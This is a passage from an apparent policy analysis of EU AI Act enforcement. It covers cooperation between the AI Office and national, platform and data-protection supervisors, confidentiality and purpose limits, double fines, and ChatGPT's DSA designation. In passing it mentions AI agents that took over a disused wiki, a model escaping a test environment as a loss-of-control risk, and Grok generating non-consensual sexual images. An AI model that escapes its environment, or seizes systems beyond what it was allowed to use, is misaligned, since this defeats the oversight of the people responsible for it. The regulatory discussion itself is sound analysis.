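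The Office can ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf. The Irish authority might interview the company's managers, for example, under its powers in Irish law. Article 75a says that the authority "may" do this, which suggests that it can decline. But paragraph 1b of *Article 75* requires national authorities to cooperate actively and provide the "necessary assistance", so a refusal would need a good reason. (Paragraph 1b refers to the Office's powers in general, so it could arguably cover cases about models too, but it appears in an article about AI systems.)

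National staff can also join the Office's work as experts, investigators or auditors if the authority that employs them agrees. An authority with only a few AI specialists may not want to lose them for months, although they would return with experience of a leading lab's products. The information these teams obtain must go to the relevant national authorities, which gives those authorities another reason to take part.

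The Portuguese market surveillance authority has a smaller role. It must assist the Office if the Office needs access to data or an AI system belonging to the public employment agency. The Office must also notify it before restricting the tool on the Portuguese market or withdrawing it. But like incident reports, copies of information requests go only to the authority where the company or its legal representative is based, so the Portuguese authority might learn of the case quite late.

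Recital 33 of the AI Omnibus protects these safeguards by stating that the Office may not rely on a more general power to avoid the conditions on a specific one. The Office could not, for example, use its general market surveillance powers to inspect the Irish office without telling the Irish authority. It can still ask about the underlying model under Article 91, which gives national authorities no right to know. A case about a chatbot or a hiring tool will often involve both the system and the model, and the Office can decide which power to use for each question.

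The Commission's separate regulation on access to the file and limitation periods in cases about AI systems is still a draft. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft but asks for stronger protection of third parties that give the Commission information.

### What the AI Office can do for national authorities

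The AI Office also has to help national authorities, since they still supervise most products built on general-purpose models. The most useful provision is probably the 30-day procedure in Article 75(3), for authorities that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without information about its model. They must keep any information the Office supplies confidential.

The Office decides what is relevant, and Article 75 gives the authority no way to contest its decision. Paragraph 3 also does not oblige the Office to produce new information. If neither the lab nor the Office has ever tested the model for age bias, the Office could correctly reply after 30 days that it has nothing to send.

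Paragraph 2 covers general-purpose AI systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. An example is an office assistant that drafts letters and analyses spreadsheets but can also rank job applicants for an employer. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, the authority and the AI Office must evaluate its compliance together. The authority must also inform the Board and the other national authorities. If the same group provides both the assistant and its model, the Office will normally have exclusive competence anyway, so paragraph 2 matters most for assistants that other firms build on a lab's model.

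Article 74(11) of the 2024 text lets market surveillance authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states. National authorities can run these investigations together or with the Commission, and the AI Office must help coordinate them. Investigators could compare hiring tools from several firms and find that the tools share a model. But no authority has to take part, and Article 74(11) gives participants no new power over the model's provider.

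National authorities also go through the AI Office to request support from the scientific panel. According to a recital in the rules on the panel, the Office should process necessary and proportionate requests promptly. An authority that has never tested a language model may need the panel's advice before it can work out what to ask the lab.

### A hiring tool in 2028

The following example uses invented dates, but the actual 30-day limit from Article 75(3), to show how long this help could take. Suppose an unrelated recruitment firm launches a hiring tool in January 2028, after the high-risk rules for recruitment have begun to apply.

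1. **1 February:** A rejected applicant complains to the market surveillance authority that the tool ranks older people lower. The authority demands the firm's documents, data and code.
2. **1 March:** The authority finds nothing wrong with the firm's instructions to the model. But when it submits pairs of CVs that differ only in the year of graduation, the older applicant nearly always scores lower. It suspects the model and asks the lab for its technical documentation.
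3. **15 March:** The lab sends the documentation, which covers training and general testing but not how the model treats different age groups. The lab declines to share any further test results.
4. **20 March:** The authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request that explains what is missing and how it has tried to get it.
5. **22 March:** The Office finds no results on age in its own files. It sends the lab a request under Article 91, with two weeks to answer.
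6. **5 April:** The lab supplies tests of an earlier version of the model, which show a small but consistent preference for younger applicants. It has not repeated them on the current version.
7. **19 April:** This is the Office's last day to send the authority the relevant information.

The authority would have an answer 78 days after the complaint, which is quick for a legal investigation. It could then order the recruitment firm to fix the tool, perhaps by removing dates from the model's input or by choosing another model. But it could not order the lab to retrain the model, and other hiring tools built on the same model might have the same fault.

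The lab could ask for more time to answer the Article 91 request, but Article 75(3) does not pause the 30-day period while the Office waits. The Office could therefore reach 19 April with no information to pass on.

The lack of tests on the current version is a bigger problem. The Office could test the model itself only under Article 92, after consulting the Board. It would need either doubts about the lab's compliance or a systemic risk to investigate, and age bias in hiring might not count as a systemic risk. Under Article 88(2), the authority could ask the Office to use its powers, but the Office would have no deadline to reply.

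The authority may do better to buy ordinary commercial access to the model and run its pairs of CVs through it without the recruitment firm's software. If the gap remains, the model is very likely the cause. That result would give the authority much stronger evidence to send to the Office, though it would not show why the model favours younger applicants.

### What works before December 2027

Several of these routes are of little use today because they depend on the postponed high-risk rules.

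| Route | Useful before December 2027? |
|---|---|
| Asking the lab for its technical documentation (Article 53) | Yes, for most models released since 2 August 2025 |
| Asking the AI Office to use its powers over a model (Article 88(2)) | Yes, but without a deadline |
| Asking the AI Office to assess a system that it supervises (Article 75(2a)) | Yes, for banned practices and transparency duties |
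| Helping the AI Office to investigate such a system (Articles 75(1b) to (1d) and 75a) | Yes, for the same rules |
| Support from the scientific panel | Yes |
| Joint compliance evaluations (Article 75(2)) | Doubtful |
| Model information within 30 days (Article 75(3)) | Hardly |
| Joint investigations (Article 74(11)) | Hardly |

It is unclear whether authorities can already carry out joint compliance evaluations, because paragraph 2 refers to breaches of "the requirements laid down in this Regulation". An authority could argue that these requirements include the transparency duties, which already apply. A company could answer that the paragraph concerns systems with a high-risk purpose, and that the requirements for those systems do not apply yet. The other two routes explicitly mention high-risk systems, and an authority can hardly establish that a hiring tool breaches high-risk requirements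 that do not yet bind its provider.

The delay affects national authorities more than the AI Office. They already have to help the Office with its cases about AI systems, but an authority that needs facts about the model inside another firm's hiring tool is not guaranteed an answer until the high-risk rules start. By then, the Office will have had 16 months of experience questioning model providers, while the authority may never have sent the Office a request about a model.

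The change in December 2027 will be gradual. Tools of a type already on the market are exempt, so the 30-day procedure will at first help mainly with new or redesigned products. Also from December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them and send the results to their market surveillance authority. Those assessments could alert an authority to a problem with a hiring tool before anyone has complained.

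## What supervisors may share with one another

Suppose the AI Office has the lab's test results on age bias, and the national authority investigating the hiring tool needs them. Whether the Office may send them depends on three sets of rules that people often confuse. Confidentiality rules determine who may see information, purpose limitation rules determine what recipients may use it for, and rules on access to the file determine how much of the evidence an accused company may see.

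An official may be allowed to read a document but not to use it in a case she is handling. A company's outside lawyers may read evidence that most supervisors will never see.

| | Main rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Article 78 of the AI Act; Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Everyone who applies the Act; EU officials and the Commission's experts |
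| Purpose limitation | Article 75a(8) of the AI Act | Information the AI Office collects about AI systems under its exclusive competence |
| Access to the file | Articles 8 and 9 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Providers of general-purpose models that face a fine |

### Confidentiality

Article 78, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. They must also protect the effective implementation of the Act, so an authority can keep a planned inspection secret from the company. Trade secret protection has exceptions, notably for people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

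Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary". They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. These rules are sensible for source code and personal data, but they could weaken early warning. A complaint that looks minor in March may matter in October if four other countries have received similar ones by then. An authority that closes its case in the meantime would do well to keep a short note of the model, the version and the fault. Such a note probably contains nothing the authority has to delete.

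Article 78(4) is the most useful provision for cooperation because it preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. An authority cannot refuse an exchange that the Act requires just because the documents contain trade secrets. But Article 78(4) only preserves rights granted elsewhere, and the Act gives national authorities few rights to information about models.

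Article 339 of the Treaty also binds EU officials to professional secrecy, especially about companies, even after they leave their jobs. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, independent experts who evaluate models must comply with this duty too. National officials must follow their own countries' secrecy laws, which may differ.

Confidentiality also limits the updates an authority gets on a case it has asked the Office to take up. Recital 34, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists the opening of proceedings, a fine and a withdrawal from the market as examples of what the Office should report. The authority will therefore know how the case is progressing but may not know the evidence. When the case ends, the Office must publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty.

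Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, have a stronger right to information. Under Article 77, as amended by the AI Omnibus, they can request any information that a market surveillance authority has created or holds under the Act, if they need it for their work. The authority must give them access and, where necessary, first get the information from the provider or deployer. An equality body helping the rejected job applicant could ask for the file on the hiring tool, possibly including what the AI Office sent about the model.

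Article 77 does not mention the AI Office, but a 2025 working document of the Council of the EU states that the Office must fulfil the cooperation duties towards these bodies when it acts as a market surveillance authority. The document discusses the Commission's proposal rather than the final law, but the recitals of the AI Omnibus also give the Office the role and responsibility of such an authority.

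### Purpose limitation

Article 75a(8) provides that information the AI Office collects under Article 75a "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". If the Office investigates the sister company's hiring tool and shares its findings with the Portuguese authority, that authority can use them against an employer that breaches the AI Act, but not to enforce consumer law.

This can be awkward for authorities with several jobs, such as Latvia's consumer protection centre and Italy's cybersecurity agency. Staff who learn something under the AI Act that would be useful in another of their cases would have to obtain it again by other means to use it there.

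The sentence does not cover information about models, because the Office collects that under Articles 91 and 92, which contain no similar limit. A lab could still argue that the Commission has to state the purpose of each request and may not use the answer for anything else. The EU's Court of Justice has reasoned this way in competition cases, but it also allowed authorities to treat what they had learned as a reason to open a new investigation. If the Court took the same approach to the AI Act, another supervisor could follow up a lead from the Office but would have to collect its own evidence.

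### What the accused company may see

A model provider can ask for the file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. It then receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, named in advance by the provider, can normally read everything unredacted but may not show it to the provider. If one of these advisers joins the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, the adviser and the provider must both tell the Commission.

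The Commission can require these advisers to read some documents on its premises. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document even from them if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the company's defence. The company may use what it learns only in the current proceedings and in related ones under the AI Act.

An authority can send the Office evidence fairly safely, because the provider normally has no access to national authorities' own papers. People outside government have less protection. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for such proceedings accepts that the provider's side may get access to them. They may have to mark each business secret, justify the claim and supply a version without it. If they don't, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential.

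If the Commission wants to disclose information that a person claims is secret, that person has one week to object. The Commission can override the objection but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. These rules may be enough to deter a small recruitment firm that depends on the lab's model from complaining.

Cases about AI systems will have their own rules on access to the file. The AI Omnibus gives companies access under a "negotiated disclosure" and lets the AI Office set the terms if the parties disagree. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under the draft regulation published on 12 October, companies would see the file only through outside advisers. The Commission planned to adopt the regulation by the end of the year.

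### The consent condition in recital 32

Under Recital 32 of the AI Omnibus, the authorities that enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act should coordinate and exchange views regularly. But they should use information obtained under one law for supervision and enforcement under the other "only provided the undertaking agrees".

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, so a document it passes to the Commission team that supervises platforms stays within the Commission. The condition therefore concerns purpose rather than secrecy.

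As part of a recital, the condition guides interpretation but does not bind on its own, and none of the articles that the AI Omnibus added on the Office's powers over AI systems repeats the condition. Article 75a(8) comes closest, but it covers only information about AI systems and has no exception for consent. There are three situations:

- For information about an AI system, Article 75a(8) already prevents the platform team from using it. The recital suggests that the company can waive this protection, which seems reasonable, since the company could simply hand over the same documents again.
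- For information about a model, the recital is the only text in the AI Act or the AI Omnibus that mentions consent. The Commission could argue that a recital cannot create a prohibition, particularly one in a passage about AI systems. The company would reply that lawmakers wrote "information obtained pursuant to one Regulation" and made no exception for models.
- For information that the platform team has and the AI Office wants, Article 75a(8) is no help to the company. It would have to rely on the recital and on any limits in the Digital Services Act.

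Companies may sometimes agree to sharing, because it saves them from answering the same question twice. Requiring their consent will therefore cause little trouble in routine supervision. But they are much less likely to agree when the document suggests a breach, which is when sharing matters most.

### Source code, dangerous findings and police data

National authorities can see the source code of a high-risk system only under two conditions in Article 74(13), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's documents must have failed to show whether it does. An authority could hardly meet the first condition for the hiring tool before those requirements start in December 2027.

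The AI Office can already obtain a model's source code and weights, but it has little reason to pass them on. An authority that wants to know whether a model is biased towards younger applicants needs test results, and very few authorities would know how to use the weights. When the Commission hires outside experts to evaluate a model, it must first check their security arrangements, and it can dismiss any who fail to keep information safe.

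Dangerous findings are harder to handle because a report on, for example, whether a model can write working cyberattacks may contain the attacks. Article 78 requires "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" for everything the authorities obtain but sets no higher standard for hazardous material. It requires security clearance only for staff who read certain police and migration documents. Unless someone classifies the report, an official without clearance could lawfully receive it.

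The special rules for the police, border, immigration and asylum authorities cover high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement and migration:

- Authorities must consult both the authority that supplied confidential information and the deployer before they disclose it, if disclosure would endanger public and national security.
- They may not exchange sensitive operational data at all. This is data about police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings.
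- If a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider, the system's technical documentation stays on its premises. The supervisor can see it immediately or get a copy, but only staff with the right clearance may read it.

Suppose a police force uses a lab's tool to summarise witness statements, and a summary includes a confession that nobody made. The data protection authority that supervises the police could tell the AI Office about the fault and the conditions under which it occurs, but could not send the case file. In most cases the Office could probably reproduce the fault with made-up statements.

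It is unclear whether the duty to consult applies beyond policing and migration. On a literal reading of Article 78(3), it does not, so the AI Office would not have to consult the Irish authority before disclosing what that authority had told it in confidence about a hiring tool. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is stricter. In the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, disclosure always requires the originating authority's prior agreement. An authority that handles one product under both laws could therefore block disclosure under the Cyber Resilience Act but might have no right to be consulted under the AI Act.

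### Authorities outside the EU

The companies behind the summer's incidents are American, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

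The paragraph mentions only "regulatory authorities", so Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models but does not regulate them, may not qualify. Supervisors can still discuss public information and general methods with such bodies. For confidential material, the simplest solution is often to ask the lab to send the same material to both the supervisor and the other body.

### How the information travels

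Under the implementing regulation, providers and the Commission exchange documents digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. If a file contains malware or doesn't open, the Commission treats it as not received. When a provider supplies data in real time through a programming interface, the Commission decides how and for how long it must do so.

National authorities already record product checks in ICSMS, the EU's market surveillance database, which the Commission can also access. The database suits simple physical products better than AI models, because the most important part of a hiring tool, for example, may be an underlying model that the product record does not mention. A newer channel, the AI Act Single Information Platform, will contain an automated tool for deployers' fundamental rights assessments. The results could help authorities compare products, particularly if deployers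 name the underlying model.

None of these channels is designed for the AI Office to share evidence about models with national authorities. The Act routes some requests through single points of contact but does not specify which system to use. A contact point that receives test results by ordinary email would still have to meet the security standard in Article 78.

### Four requests

Labs that have signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office a safety report for each model with systemic risk. A national authority has no right to obtain the full report from the Office, but it can ask the lab for technical documentation and, once the high-risk rules apply, use the 30-day procedure. It may request only what is strictly necessary, so an authority investigating age bias could hardly justify asking for the chapter on biological weapons. The AI Act does not settle whether the Office may share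 the full report voluntarily, but the Office probably may if the authority can explain why it needs the whole report to apply the Act.

Under the AI Act, a bank supervisor's right to the results of the Office's evaluation of a model that many banks use depends on why it wants them. If it is supervising a bank's credit-scoring system as a market surveillance authority, it has the same rights as any other national authority. If it is concerned about the stability of the banks, it has no right to the results, even if the same person makes both requests. A supervisor that lawfully obtains results for its work on the credit-scoring system may also want to use them to assess the banks' dependence on one supplier. Article 75a(8) prohibits this reuse if the results are about an AI system under the Office's exclusive competence. It is uncertain whether the supervisor may reuse results about a model.

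The Commission's platform team wants the AI Office's file on a chatbot inside a very large social network because the file suggests that the chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves. The team may not use documents collected under Article 75a in its own case unless the company agrees. It can request the same documents from the company under the Digital Services Act, but this takes time and shows the company what the team is looking for. Recital 32 also lets the team ask for the Office's opinion on an earlier or parallel risk assessment. The Office can hardly form that opinion without relying on what it has read, so it is unclear how specific the opinion may be. The Office could probably advise the team to look at the chatbot's conversations with minors, but it almost certainly could not attach those conversations.

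A national security agency that asks for details of a model's ability to break into industrial control systems has no right to them under the AI Act, because Article 78 treats national security as a reason to protect information. The article still leaves room for warnings, so the Office could tell governments that the capability exists, how serious it is and which systems are exposed. It is much less certain that the Office could also share the method, since professional secrecy covers the lab's information and the agency does not apply the AI Act. The agency might do better to ask the lab, which can share its own secrets for as long as it is willing to.

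### How freely should supervisors share?

The best reason for supervisors to share more is that the AI Office and the national authorities each have only part of the evidence. Reports from other supervisors would help the Office check what providers claim about their own models. Companies would also benefit, because they would not have to give the same document to several supervisors.

A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) makes a stronger criticism, that Article 78 creates a structural imbalance in favour of secrecy. The post proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms, which is a good principle. However, it quotes Article 78 as stating that confidentiality must not hinder enforcement, and that sentence is not in the official text. Article 78(4) partly serves the same purpose by preserving the authorities' rights to exchange information.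 The larger obstacle is that national authorities have so few such rights over models.

Labs have good reasons to want strict limits on what supervisors share. A description of how a lab trained its model can be very valuable to a competitor, and every additional authority that holds a copy is another target for hackers. These are strong reasons not to circulate weights, code and training methods to dozens of authorities, but they give little reason to withhold a finding that a particular version of a model ranks older applicants lower.

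Leaks of hazardous knowledge are less likely to involve many documents but could do far more harm. A supervisor cannot recall a working exploit or a useful step towards a biological weapon once it is public. Even a supervisor with a legitimate interest in such knowledge can usually manage with a description of the danger and of who is exposed to it.

The effect on providers' candour is the hardest to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission documents about their incidents voluntarily. If labs expect everything they submit to reach other supervisors with the power to fine them, their lawyers will probably let them volunteer less. This matters less for information the Commission knows to ask for, since it can demand an answer, than for near misses that no rule clearly requires a lab to report, such as the agents that took over a disused wiki. A promise not to pass on voluntary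 reports of near misses, except to prevent serious harm, might be worth the loss of information to other supervisors.

Publishing more would avoid some of these disputes. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that labs decide what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. A bank supervisor could then see that a lab had stopped testing a model before checking how it handles payments, and could act on that without anyone's consent. The taxonomy would not reveal test results, though, and labs might describe their choices in terms too general to be useful.

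The article also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside leading labs. Such teams would learn things that are never written down, so it would become more urgent to decide what they may tell national authorities. In the meantime, the AI Office could write two versions of each important finding. Every authority that needs to act would get a short one identifying the model, its version, the fault and the affected products. The full one, with the methods and data, would go only to the few authorities that can use them and keep them safe.

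## Working with platform and data protection supervisors

A chatbot that searches the web and stores its users' conversations can fall under three EU laws at once. The AI Office supervises it under the AI Act, another Commission team may supervise it under the Digital Services Act, and data protection authorities supervise how it handles personal data under the GDPR. None of these laws fully sets out how its supervisors should work with the others, so the supervisors rely partly on general principles of EU law.

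### The duty of sincere cooperation

Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU and its member states to assist each other, "in full mutual respect", in carrying out tasks under the Treaties. This duty is very general, but in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 4 July 2023) the EU's Court of Justice derived something close to a procedure from it.

In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and outside websites without the users' consent. It considered the practice an abuse of Meta's market power, partly because it found that the practice breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR when the regulation makes data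 protection authorities responsible for enforcing it.

The Court allowed it where the finding is necessary to establish the abuse, but the competition authority must first do the following:

1. It checks whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
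2. It consults the data protection authority if it is unsure what an earlier ruling covers, if that authority is already investigating, or if nobody is investigating but it suspects a breach of the GDPR. It may have to wait for the other authority's decision.
3. The data protection authority must answer within a reasonable time. If it does not object or does not answer, the competition authority can continue.

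The Bundeskartellamt had contacted two German data protection authorities and the Irish one before its decision. None was investigating similar facts and none objected.

The same steps should work between AI and data protection supervisors. Suppose the market surveillance authority investigating the hiring tool wants to base part of its decision on a finding that the recruitment firm collected CVs unlawfully. It would have to ask the data protection authority first, but that authority could not block the case by ignoring the request.

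It is less certain how far the judgment binds the AI Office, because the case concerned national authorities. The Treaty duty is mutual, so the Office could hardly ignore a data protection authority's decision on the same model. But the Court has not decided whether the Office would have to follow it. For platforms, Recital 32 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* states that supervisors under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act should respect loyal cooperation, another name for the same principle.

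The judgment does little to ensure that authorities warn each other early. The duty to consult applies when an authority is about to apply another authority's law, but not when it merely learns something the other would want to know. If a data protection authority discovers that a model reveals people's addresses, it can decide the whole case under the GDPR without telling the AI Office. The general duty to assist arguably requires a warning, but that would be hard to enforce.

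### Two fines for the same conduct

Supervisors who act on the same facts also have to avoid punishing a company twice. Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a second trial or punishment for the same offence, a principle known as *ne bis in idem*. It covers large administrative fines as well as criminal penalties. It applies only when the first decision is final and the second case concerns the same company and the same facts, whatever the offence is called in law.

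The Court of Justice set out in *bpost* (C-117/20, 22 March 2022) when a company can lawfully be fined a second time for the same conduct. Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discount system, and a court later annulled the fine. The competition authority then fined bpost about €37.4 million over the same system. The Court accepted that two authorities can pursue the same conduct if their laws have different, complementary aims. But clear rules must allow the company to foresee both cases and the coordination between the authorities. The authorities must also coordinate in practice, act close together in time, and keep the total penalty proportionate to the seriousness of the offences.

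*Nordzucker* (C-151/20), decided the same day, concerned two authorities enforcing the same law. Germany's competition authority had issued a final decision on a cartel that mentioned a telephone call between two sugar producers about the Austrian market. Austria's competition authority wanted to act on the same call. The Court held that it could do so only if the German decision had not already dealt with the cartel's object or effects in Austria. Two authorities that apply the same competition rules pursue the same aim, so they cannot rely on the justification from *bpost*.

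If the AI Office fines a lab under the AI Act and the Commission then fines it under the Digital Services Act for the same chatbot design, the relevant test is the one in *bpost*. Recital 32 provides some of the coordination that test requires. Under it, supervisors should take into account any final fine on the same provider for the same conduct, including under other EU or national laws, so that the total remains proportionate.

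*Nordzucker* matters more for national market surveillance authorities. If France fines the recruitment firm for harm to applicants in France, Spain can probably still fine it for harm in Spain, but probably not if the French decision already covers applicants across the EU. An authority that acts first should therefore state in its decision which countries' applicants it has considered. Neither judgment prevents the AI Office from fining the lab for its model while a national authority fines the recruitment firm for its tool, because the lab and the firm are different companies.

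### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that it is the first AI chatbot to fall under that law. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the 45 million threshold.

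OpenAI had already reported 120.4 million search users in October 2025, and the Commission aimed to decide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*. The decision still took a while, but the open question was legal and did not concern user numbers. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains that the question was whether a service that writes its own answers, instead of returning a list of links, is a search engine. The article argues that it is, because the definition should depend on what the service does.

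Recital 119 of the AI Act supported that argument with the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because people can also chat with it without searching the web.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the decision covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational function, and that designation as a platform would have given OpenAI protection from liability. But as a search engine, ChatGPT is not subject to the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interface design (Article 25) or its specific article on protecting minors (Article 28), which apply only to online platforms.

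OpenAI's additional duties under the Digital Services Act start in January 2027. Under Article 34, it must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on them. This assessment covers risks from a service and its use, whereas the AI Act starts from a model's capabilities. Article 35 requires OpenAI to reduce the risks it finds, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) notes that companies choose their own auditors. OpenAI must also give vetted researchers access to data and publish a repository of its advertisements.

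It is still unclear whether the risk assessment has to cover ordinary conversations. Article 34 includes a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one. They add that, even if this argument fails, OpenAI must examine how the model's design and training affect what the search function shows. The argument for including chat seems right when a conversation leads to a search, since the same model decides what to look up and how to present it. It is much weaker for a long conversation without any searches. Snapchat is a discouraging precedent for including conversations, because the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its messaging.

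### Who supervises what at ChatGPT

Within the Commission, the platform team enforces the Digital Services Act and the AI Office enforces the AI Act. Both belong to the same department, which should make it easier for them to coordinate. The platform team alone enforces Articles 34, 35 and 37 of the Digital Services Act against very large services. The AI Office supervises both the models behind ChatGPT and ChatGPT itself as an AI system. It would supervise ChatGPT even without the chatbot's designation under the Digital Services Act, because OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot.

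Each member state also has a digital services coordinator, the national authority responsible for the Digital Services Act. Ireland's is Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, and it works with the Commission on ChatGPT because OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland. It can enforce the law's general duties against OpenAI unless the Commission has opened proceedings on the same matter. It also decides which researchers get access to OpenAI's internal data. Coordinators elsewhere can take complaints and ask the Commission to examine a suspected breach. All the coordinators sit with the Commission on the European Board for Digital Services.

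Even the Commission can struggle to keep track of which coordinator supervises which platform. When it designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, its press release and its supervision page differed on who supervises Reddit, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

The Grok case shows why both Commission teams are necessary. In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Board for Digital Services welcomed the Commission's investigation and called for coordinated action on chatbot risks, according to MLex's *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators say* (2026). But Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) warned that the Digital Services Act might allow the Commission to act against X but not against Grok itself. The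 AI Omnibus has since narrowed that gap. The AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, and since 2 December 2026 it can enforce the new ban on systems that produce such images.

### The "first point of entry"

If an AI system is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine, the "first point of entry" under Recital 32 is the Digital Services Act's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit. The AI Office should therefore start from the company's existing assessment and not ask for a second one covering the same risks. The platform team can also ask the Office whether a practice is banned under the AI Act.

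This is sensible, but the need for consent and the delay before publication are practical problems. The same recital allows supervisors to reuse information from one law under the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office could ask OpenAI directly for a copy of the assessment, or wait for the public version. The wait could be long, because a company may publish its assessment as late as three months after it receives the audit report. The first platforms, designated in April 2023, published theirs in November 2024. On a similar timetable, OpenAI's would appear around April 2028. Independent researchers may be quicker, and the AI Office can read their published findings without anyone's consent.

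The other problem is how far an assessment under the Digital Services Act shows compliance with the AI Act. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, supervisors should presume that the corresponding AI Act duties are fulfilled when a model is embedded in a very large platform or search engine, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. OpenAI could therefore argue that a good assessment of election risks in ChatGPT also satisfies Article 55.

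That argument should be applied narrowly. The Digital Services Act contains little about a model that escapes from a test environment, so the presumption cannot cover that risk. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* points out that other companies do not become very large search engines just by using the models OpenAI sells them. An assessment of ChatGPT reveals little about how the same model behaves in a hiring tool.

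ChatGPT's position under the two laws is also the subject of Lena-Maria Böswald's *Different Risks, Different Rules?*, a paper from interface's *Strengthening the Digital Public Sphere and Platform Regulation* programme. The platform team and the AI Office could map the overlap themselves in a shared risk matrix. A simple one for ChatGPT could look like this:

| Risk | Digital Services Act assessment | AI Act duties for the model | AI Act duties for the chatbot |
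|---|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation | Required | Required if it amounts to harmful manipulation | Transparency about AI-generated content |
| Emotional dependence among minors | Required for search; disputed for conversations | Only if the provider identifies it as systemic | Banned if the chatbot exploits their age and is likely to cause significant harm |
| Less visibility for news publishers | Required, as a risk to media pluralism | Unlikely | None |
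| Help with biological weapons | Possibly, as a risk to public security | Required | None specific |
| Escape from a test environment | Unlikely | Required, as a loss-of-control risk | None |

The main benefit of a matrix would be to expose gaps. In the second row, each law covers part of the problem, and each supervisor might assume that another is handling the rest. A matrix would also save OpenAI from describing the same risk twice in different words. It could do harm if supervisors used it to pass responsibility for risks to one another. Two supervisors often need to examine the same risk, because the platform team looks at how many people a bad answer reaches and the AI Office looks at why the model gave it.

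The two teams also need to agree on remedies. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU tar kontrollen över AI med DSA*, a critical Swedish blog post, argues that vague duties to reduce systemic risk encourage OpenAI and the Commission to choose cautious, restrictive solutions. He may be too pessimistic, but if two supervisors ask for safeguards separately, the result could easily be more restrictions than either would want alone.

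### Who supervises personal data

National authorities enforce the GDPR, and data protection has no equivalent of the AI Office. They enforce it against any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, which the law calls a controller. A lab is normally the controller when it trains a model on personal data, and an employer is usually the controller when it ranks applicants with a hiring tool. The same model can therefore fall to one authority for its training and to many others for its use. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment leads. For OpenAI, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission.

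A data protection authority can demand information about a model, inspect premises, prohibit processing and impose fines of up to 4% of global annual turnover. The AI Office's exclusive competence does not limit these powers, and the authority does not need to show that the risk is systemic or that the model exceeded a compute threshold.

Data protection authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board. On 17 December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which answers three questions about AI models.

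The first question is whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The Board says this depends on the model. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or an ordinary query. The developer must be able to show this, and claiming that the model contains numbers and no names is not enough.

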